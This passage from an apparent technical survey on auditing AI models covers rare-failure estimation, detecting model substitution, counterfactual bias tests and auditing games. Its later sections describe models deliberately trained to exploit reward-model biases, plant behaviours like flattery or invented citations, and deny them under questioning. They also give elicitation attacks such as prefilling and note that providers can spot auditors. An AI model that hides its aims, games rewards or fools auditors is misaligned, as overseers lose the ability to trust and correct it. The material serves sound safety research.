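and estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten most dangerous prompts in the small set. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The left side falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in $n$, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts. The worst of those prompts would then produce the output about 1.7% of the time.

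Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores.

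An auditor with only text access can estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts remained accurate. Repeated sampling takes many more queries and cannot measure probabilities far below 1 in 100 for a single prompt. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which need not be true of attackers' prompts.

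With access to the weights, Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common and then corrected for having done so. They steered the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampled $k$ answers $x_i$ from it, and computed

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time and each is 2,000 times likelier there than in the original. About 100 of 500 samples are harmful, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, the auditor would see no harmful answers 95% of the time. On five open-weight models, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

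Earlier work studied rare prompts instead of rare answers to a fixed prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular token as the most likely next token. The true rates, measured on 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. Two approaches did better than ordinary sampling. The more accurate one used gradients to search for inputs that produced the token. The other split recorded activations into two parts and recombined them into billions of artificial examples.

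*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that searching for inputs can also fail completely. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that works and returns an estimate of zero. The paper's method starts from typical activations and moves towards the rare output in steps. At each step it keeps the activations that come closest, records the share kept, and creates variations of them. The estimate is the product of these shares, so seven steps that each keep one in ten would give 1 in 10 million. This method was more accurate than recombining activations on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer that bias. None of the models in either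 paper had more than four layers, so neither study shows that these methods work on a commercial model.

### Comparing the served model with a trusted copy

A failure rate applies only to the model that produced the sample, and customers may be getting a different one. Many buy access through relays, companies that resell other developers' models. *KBF* (2026) notes that the price gap between flagship and budget models gives relays a reason to substitute the cheaper ones. Even the original provider may update a model without notice or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

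Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) made several models much less likely to identify themselves correctly by adding a system prompt that called them LLaMA. When asked for technical details such as their size or precision, models gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the interface under test and to a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor then counts how many positions match in every pair of answers. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, two from the interface match at 24, and one from each match at 18. The test statistic is

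$$20 + 24 - 2 \times 18 = 8$$

If both sources serve the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates the statistic to find out whether 8 is larger than chance would produce.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power (the share of altered models it flags) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used a stricter 1% false-alarm limit to test 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag does not prove dishonesty, since a provider may have implemented a sampling setting incorrectly.

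The test can also compare an interface's current answers with its earlier ones. An auditor who evaluated a closed model before release could save a set of its answers and later compare them with those from the public service. Both samples need the same settings, because a new system prompt or safety filter could change the answers even if the model stayed the same. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to the same model version, even after updates replace it, so that others can repeat their work.

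### Telling substitution from ordinary settings

Honest providers often choose their own temperature, default system prompt and penalties for repeated words, usually without saying so. An auditor's test that ignores these differences will wrongly flag honest providers for substituting another model, but a test that allows for every reasonable setting may miss real substitutions, especially when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

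Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two by looking at individual answers. Changes in settings tend to make all the answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few very surprising ones. The endpoint needs to return only text, but the auditor must hold the claimed model's weights to calculate a score for each answer:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

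Here $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is its average under the model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores are centred on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and picks the lowest limit that keeps false alarms at or below 5% in all of them. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

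The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints run by providers the researchers treated as honest. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a substitute model that answered 5%, 10% or 25% of them.

| Claimed model and longest answer | Substitute | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
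| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 400 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a model from another family, but it can miss the previous release of the same model. It still did much better than older methods. On short answers, with the same allowance for honest settings, two other tests never detected a 10% substitution. One was an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, and the other was a 2025 test, described in *DiFR* (2025), that ranks each answer among about 100 generated locally. The allowance also has to be broad. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of it, they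 falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short answers.

Nobody outside the company can run this test on a closed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text from the relay and from an endpoint the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own. The auditor sends both the same five simple questions many times, such as a request to pick a number from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often. If the official endpoint returns 7 in 30 of 50 answers and the relay does so in 12 of 50, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests if both served the same model. The method combines the evidence from all five questions.

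Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using 250 requests to the relay. The test cost less than five cents in the cases they priced. Changed settings can trigger a false alarm, and the test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model with a hidden system prompt or an added search tool. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tools a model chooses, because small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of model versions it tested.

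An auditor can detect substitution more directly with log-probabilities, comparing the numbers instead of estimating them from many answers. Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities offer stronger guarantees than text when the interface returns them. But a short list of likely tokens may not be enough for every test. When Mei and colleagues scored long Qwen answers with only the twenty most likely tokens at each position, detection of a 10% substitution fell from 69% to 8%.

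### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider sees the account, payment details and network address behind every request, as well as the prompt. It can use ordinary routing software to send a known auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The audit would then pass however many queries it used, because every answer in the sample came from the genuine model. Models may also recognise tests themselves and change their behaviour, which a later section covers.

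Even if an auditor hides its account, a provider may recognise the audit from the prompts. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could match incoming prompts against known benchmarks and return genuine or stored answers. A provider could also reduce the share of substituted answers whenever it suspects an audit. It would easily spot an auditor asking the same five questions 250 times. Mei and colleagues' method is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics problems and needs only one answer to each. Auditors can also buy access through ordinary accounts, spread requests over time, or test answers that real customers have agreed to share.

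*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a relay could also use the claimed model at the start of a conversation and switch to a substitute later, leaving the first model's text in the history. Testing only the opening reply would miss the switch.

A provider can offer stronger evidence by agreeing to sample with a known random seed. Someone who holds the weights can then repeat the sampling and check whether the tokens match, apart from small numerical differences between machines. *DiFR* uses this approach to check particular answers instead of comparing whole distributions.

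Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model is answering without holding the weights. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded. If the software includes a digital fingerprint of the weights, the customer can compare it with the fingerprint of the version the auditor tested. Every customer can make this comparison, so the provider gains little by recognising the auditor and serving it a different version. The signed statement must cover the connection that carries the customer's requests, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. It should also cover the system prompt and filters, since changing either can change the answers.

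Cai and colleagues consider attestation promising but note that it depends on specific hardware and on providers adopting it. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative. The provider proves that it ran the agreed calculation without revealing the weights, and the customer doesn't have to trust a chip. However, these proofs are slow to generate. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model.

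## Working out what a model responds to by varying its inputs

An auditor can know how often a model fails without knowing why. If a bank's model rejects 40% of loan applications, the auditor can't tell from that rate whether the applicant's gender had any influence. To find out, the auditor changes only the gender on an application and compares the two decisions. This method, called counterfactual testing, requires only text access.

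### Changing one detail at a time

A single pair of applications proves little, because random sampling can also change a decision. The auditor therefore runs many pairs. Suppose 1,000 applications each have a male and a female version. The model approves only the female version of 60 and only the male version of 30, and treats both versions of the other 910 alike. Women's approval rate is 3 percentage points higher. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ:

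$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

If gender had no effect, a value this large would occur by chance about 1.6 times in 1,000. That is strong evidence if the auditor tested only gender. But an auditor who tests 50 features will probably see a few apparent effects by luck. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 50, giving 1 in 1,000, so this result would no longer count as significant.

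In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, proposes features that might matter, and writes two versions of each application for every feature. The audited model then decides on both versions. Their program reports features that significantly change the decisions but that the audited model rarely cites as a reason. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. To test the method, the researchers put secret biases into another model's system prompt, and the program found 85% of them.

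It is hard to rewrite a text so that only one thing changes. For example, a new first name can also suggest a different age, class or ethnicity. A quality check in Arcuschin and colleagues' program removed 42% of the proposed features because the rewrites meant to vary them also changed something else. The program also cannot find a bias unless a person or model proposes testing for it.

The effect of varying one input can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job candidates and told them not to discriminate. With short prompts, Mistral Small 24B's interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture widened the gap to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.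 A model that passes a simple test may therefore still be biased in use.

### Fitting a simpler model to the answers

An auditor can also vary many features at once and fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, that predicts the model's answers. The formula shows how much weight each feature carries.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The surrogate was

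$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A and $d_f$ is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's. Suppose the weight $\beta_f$ is 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for efficacy, and $\beta_0$ is zero. If A is one level safer but two levels less effective, the sum is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance.

Freedman and Toni fitted each surrogate to 4,800 answers. On new problems, the surrogates correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute that the models named as most important matched the surrogate's main attribute only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the surrogates, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. Even so, a model's stated reason is a poor substitute for varying the inputs. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) applied the same idea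 to a language model's medical predictions and found biases and inaccuracies in them.

### A blinded audit of 32 clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well a language model can carry out such an audit when the researchers know the right answers. Using records from a large stroke trial, they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about a patient. One model of each kind for each outcome gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

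The models return log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it does not. One type of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup, such as women with partial loss of vision, so that a 50% risk became 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, greater age lowered the predicted risk. The third added a sudden step at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

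GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. Its task was to produce a surrogate for the model and a list of the model's problems. Its only tool ran code and returned the model's log-odds for any patients GPT-6 Astra invented. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, each of which could score many patients.

Liu and Yang measured each surrogate's fit on real patients by

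$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's log-odds for patient $i$, $g_i$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ is the model's average. A perfect copy scores 1. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates averaged 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas that a human analyst fitted. They were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, so a doctor could not take one in at a glance.

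The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the outcome is better read as 23 successes on 24 models than as 69 successes in 72 independent trials.

A short program that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra did not have this list, but its prompt also specified the three kinds of flaw. The study therefore does not establish that a language model would find unexpected kinds of flaw, the task for which it would be most useful compared with a program.

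### Why most reported problems failed the check

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports. To pass the test that Liu and Yang set in advance, a reported step or subgroup effect had to average at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to lower the predicted risk on average. They expected at most 10% of these reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They then sorted the failures into three groups.

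| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were real steps smaller than 0.25. Two of the four kinds of model predict in steps by design, and GPT-6 Astra listed about 20 problems per run on those, compared with 1.5 on logistic regressions. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model, although the researchers chose the cut-offs for this sorting after seeing the results.

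The more serious reports were less reliable than that average suggests. The researchers could not find 62 of the 113 supposed reversals or 18 of the 55 supposed subgroup errors, and a doctor would probably worry more about either of these problems than about a small step.

The order of the list is only a limited guide to which problems are real. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only 6 of those runs. A user who does not know whether a model is flawed should therefore check even the top item, which takes only a few more queries.

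An accurate description of a model can also be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra identified 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

### Why queries worked so well here

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks, but the average fit of its surrogates rose only from 0.947 to 0.951. Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), used simulated patients and networks with up to 38,401 weights, and found that the ability to calculate mattered more than access to the weights. GPT-6 Astra did equally well with the weights or with queries alone when it could run code, but it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights when it had the weights in its prompt and could not run code.

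Clinical models are unusually easy to study through queries. A model with 25 inputs has only 300 pairs of inputs, so an auditor can test every pair. The model returns an exact number, so the auditor can measure the effect of a change precisely with one query before it and one after. The auditor can also make unlimited queries.

A language model usually offers none of these advantages. Its input is open-ended text, so there is no complete list of features to vary. Standard forms, such as loan applications, partly solve this, which is one reason bias audits often use them. The output is sampled text instead of an exact number. If a model approves an application about half the time, an auditor would need about 40,000 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point in the approval rate. Log-probabilities can replace sampling if the provider returns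 them and the model answers without reasoning first. Calls also cost money, and providers limit how many a customer can make.

Internals can help when queries are scarce. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about a few of ten input fields. The auditor, also a language model, saw answers to ten random inputs and could not choose its own, so it could not change one field at a time. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradients improved the auditor's predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. Several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit in either case.

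### Changing a concept inside the model

Some concepts are hard to isolate by editing text. Gender, for example, can show in a name, a job or a way of writing, as well as in the word "female". Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, therefore changed the concept in the model's activations. They first removed explicit mentions of it from the prompt or made them neutral. They then replaced the activations $h$ with

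$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is a steering vector for gender or race, derived from separate texts, and $\hat v$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ removes whatever signal of the concept the input already carries. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, which for gender runs from male to female, and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score, and a slope near zero means that steering along this direction hardly affects the decision.

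The tests covered open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: criminal verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. The table gives the results for credit scoring, in percentage points of predicted bad credit. A negative score means the model rated women as the better risk. The last column comes from a follow-up test with first names.

| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
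|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The largest difference was in the verdicts, where the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said. When the researchers changed the sentence from standard American English to African American English, the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a legal model, rose by 2.9 points. Steering the model towards "Black" gave a score of 19.7. On admissions and medical questions, most differences were less than one point with both methods.

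These sizes are not directly comparable because the text-based score is a gap between two groups, while the steering score is a slope whose size depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

### Real risk or a side effect of steering

Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering reveals biases that could affect real applicants. Their best evidence is the test with names, because it involves no steering. For Llama and Fin-Llama3, the names revealed a bias in the same direction as steering did, whereas stating the gender had understated or reversed it. But changing a name is itself a black-box test, so the result shows that stating the gender was a weak test and that better-chosen text could find the bias without access to internals. The agreement is also less close with a wider range of names. Llama's gap shrank from 4.26 points to 1.26 when the researchers included all names that belong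 to one gender at least 90% of the time.

Tests with ordinary inputs give much less support to the results on verdicts. When the prompt stated that the defendant was Black, all four models convicted less often, by 6 to 15 points, whereas steering towards "Black" made them convict more often. Changing the dialect also lowered convictions in three of the four models. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often associate a sentence with a different group than the one it is labelled with. The race vector may also capture something else, such as informal writing, since the researchers derived it partly from tweets. A vector derived from a different set of texts again pointed towards more convictions, but it reduced Saul-7B's score from 19.7 to 4.6.

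Steering can also change a decision for reasons that would never arise in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common ways of changing activations often push them outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

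Cyberey and colleagues took some precautions against this. They scaled each vector to the range they saw in sample texts, though these texts were usually unlike the test inputs. In credit scoring, they also checked that steering barely changed the influence of other facts, such as credit history, so steering probably did not disrupt the model in general. But they did not report steering with a random vector of the same length. If that had changed the decisions just as much, the scores would have little to do with gender or race. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used stricter controls for a different question, confirming that the altered activations stayed within their natural range and that a similar disturbance one token later had a markedly different effect.

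A low score is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the examples used to build a vector do not point in a consistent direction. A slope near zero may therefore mean that the vector is poor, even if the model uses the concept.

Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that such directions influence real decisions, because the bias they studied was already present in ordinary answers, so steering could not have created it. They tried to remove the bias by shifting the activations to the midpoint between the two groups, and the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case. This supports using steering to find concepts worth testing, but it does not confirm the size of any particular score. An auditor should still look for ordinary inputs that produce the same bias. Cyberey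 and colleagues found such inputs for credit scoring, but most of those they tried for the verdicts produced the opposite bias.

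## Searching a language model for hidden behaviour

An auditor who suspects that gender affects a model's decisions can vary the gender and compare the results. The task is harder when nobody knows what the unwanted tendency might be and the model denies having one. A model might agree with its users' mistakes, favour one country in political discussions, or fake success on programming tasks it cannot solve. To find such a tendency, the auditor has to think of it, create a situation that brings it out, and notice it in the reply.

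If the auditor finds nothing, either the model has no hidden behaviour or the search was too weak. To measure how well a search works, researchers run an auditing game, in which they plant a behaviour in a test model, usually train the model to deny it, and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Liu and Yang scored their clinical audits the same way, but their auditor's prompt specified the three kinds of flaw.

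The success rate depends partly on what counts as finding the behaviour. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives credit only when the auditor's report names the exact planted preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. A report that the model "seems biased" counts as a failure. In other studies, the auditor succeeds if any of several guesses is correct, so success rates from different games are not directly comparable.

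### Four teams and one hidden aim

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others, describes the exercise. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model first learned about 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, even where users would not want it to. Further training taught it to conceal this aim when questioned.

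Three of the teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team had only the interface and failed despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat describes two techniques that exposed the model's hidden aim. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. Some features linked to the hidden aim became active even when the questions were harmless. The other technique made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to hide the aim only in its replies as an assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed it.

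The training data probably mattered more than either technique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success in the game "relied heavily" on the data samples, which Casper and colleagues would class as outside-the-box access, not white-box access. Only one team tried with neither the weights nor the data. All three successful teams had both, so the game cannot show what the weights alone would have achieved.

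Having the model write the user's turn requires control over the format of the input, but no access to its internals. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures from the original paper, in which this method revealed information about the reward models' biases in only 1.2% of samples. A related method, in which the model continues a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person, did so in 11.4%. Even at 1.2%, a hundred samples have a 70% chance of including at least one revealing message, though the auditor still has to recognise it among the others.

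Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the game's model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Both tricks worked on it until the last stage of training, which taught it to resist questioning. After that, a hundred samples with each trick revealed almost nothing. A sparse autoencoder still found a feature that became active when the model followed one of the biases, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But the researchers already knew the model's aim when they chose this feature, which also responds to chemistry terms. They did not test whether an auditor would have understood the feature.

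Human teams can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, a search tool for the training data, and interpretability tools, which analyse activations. A single agent found the aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to their first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on the data search and the interpretability tools. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar game.

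### Getting a model to reveal a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower task. Each model knew one fact, used it in its answers, and denied knowing it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the fact from a single exchange and the output of one technique.

| Task | What the model hides | The auditor's guesses | Best technique when asked directly |
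|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word such as "gold", which it gives hints about but never says | One | Prefilling, though no technique worked well |
| Side constraint | An instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, written in the Base64 code | Five | Prefilling and writing the user's turn, both above 90% |
| User gender | That the user is a man, or a woman | One, between two options | Prefilling and writing the user's turn, both above 90% |

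In the prefilling attack, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". In the other attack, the model's reply is a refusal to reveal the secret, and the model then completes a user message that begins "Yes, it's:". Taboo resisted both attacks because its training had strongly suppressed one English word. Also asking for the word in another language notably improved the results.

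Techniques that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations often contain no trace of it. The activations were more informative when the model was answering ordinary questions, because it needed the secret to answer them.

The white-box techniques looked much stronger in an earlier draft of the paper, in which the Taboo and gender models were trained only on examples related to their secrets. This training left the secret visible in nearly all their activations. Most of this artificial advantage disappeared when Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The way a test model is taught its secret can therefore affect which kind of access appears to work best.

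The auditor in these tests also knew what kind of secret to look for. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable auditor might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation, without any special technique.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in which the auditor knew only that the model had a planted behaviour. The main set contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 behaviours appearing in four models trained in different ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One is praising the work of Anthropic researchers while giving everyone else normal feedback. Another is slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

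The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always set system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and a separate model checked whether any matched the planted one. The agent ran 896 audits in each configuration, 16 per model.

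| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it lets the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | Start the model's reply, have the model write the user's message, or have it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Read 50 suspicious conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Read the model's continuations of 20 or 100 varied texts | 58.0% |
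| Scaffolded user persona sampling | Read user messages the model wrote in 20 or 100 varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Read replies to 20 or 100 varied pairs of prompt and opening words | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal replies with replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

A scaffolded tool automates repetitive work for the agent. The agent can suggest what to explore, a second model writes varied inputs, and software runs the audited model on all of them and returns the results together. Text completion gives the audited model the beginning of a document instead of a message to answer, and the model may continue with something close to text it was trained on.

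The other four configurations used the model's internals. A second form of steering pushed the model towards the activations it has after a prefilled confession. Sparse autoencoders listed the features active on 50 general prompts. The logit lens applies the model's last table of weights to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would favour if the calculation stopped there. An activation oracle is another language model, trained to describe activations in plain language. The oracles and the confession steering were the best white-box tools, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours among the easiest models. All the scaffolded tools did better overall than any white-box tool.

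The scoring favours the agent in two ways. It does not require the agent to find out which of its suspicions is right, as a real auditor with ten suspicions would have to. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. False alarms were a serious problem in the clinical audits.

### How the behaviour got into the model

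Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, such as reports of researchers discovering the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder method trained the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter method, KTO, also penalised replies that confessed. Both methods included some conversations that displayed the behaviour, so that the models would keep it.

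According to Sheshadri and colleagues' blog post on the benchmark, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second step, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

These choices greatly affected the results. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% of audits of conversation-trained models with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. It probably did so well on the document-trained models because continuing a document closely resembles what they did in training.

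The white-box tools followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. So the finding that black-box tools win applies only to models that are relatively easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of the four groups best represents future commercial models.

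### Why good evidence often led nowhere

Some tools made it much easier to find one planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the document-trained version with the milder secrecy training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion. The autoencoder listed features about AI governance and regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about policy.

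The model that favoured Anthropic researchers was harder to audit, and no white-box tool helped. Using scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version with milder secrecy training and 14 of 16 audits of the other. When the model wrote messages as a user, it repeatedly introduced itself as Anthropic staff. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

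Many tools nevertheless helped the agent less than their output suggested they would. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not raise the agent's success rate. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

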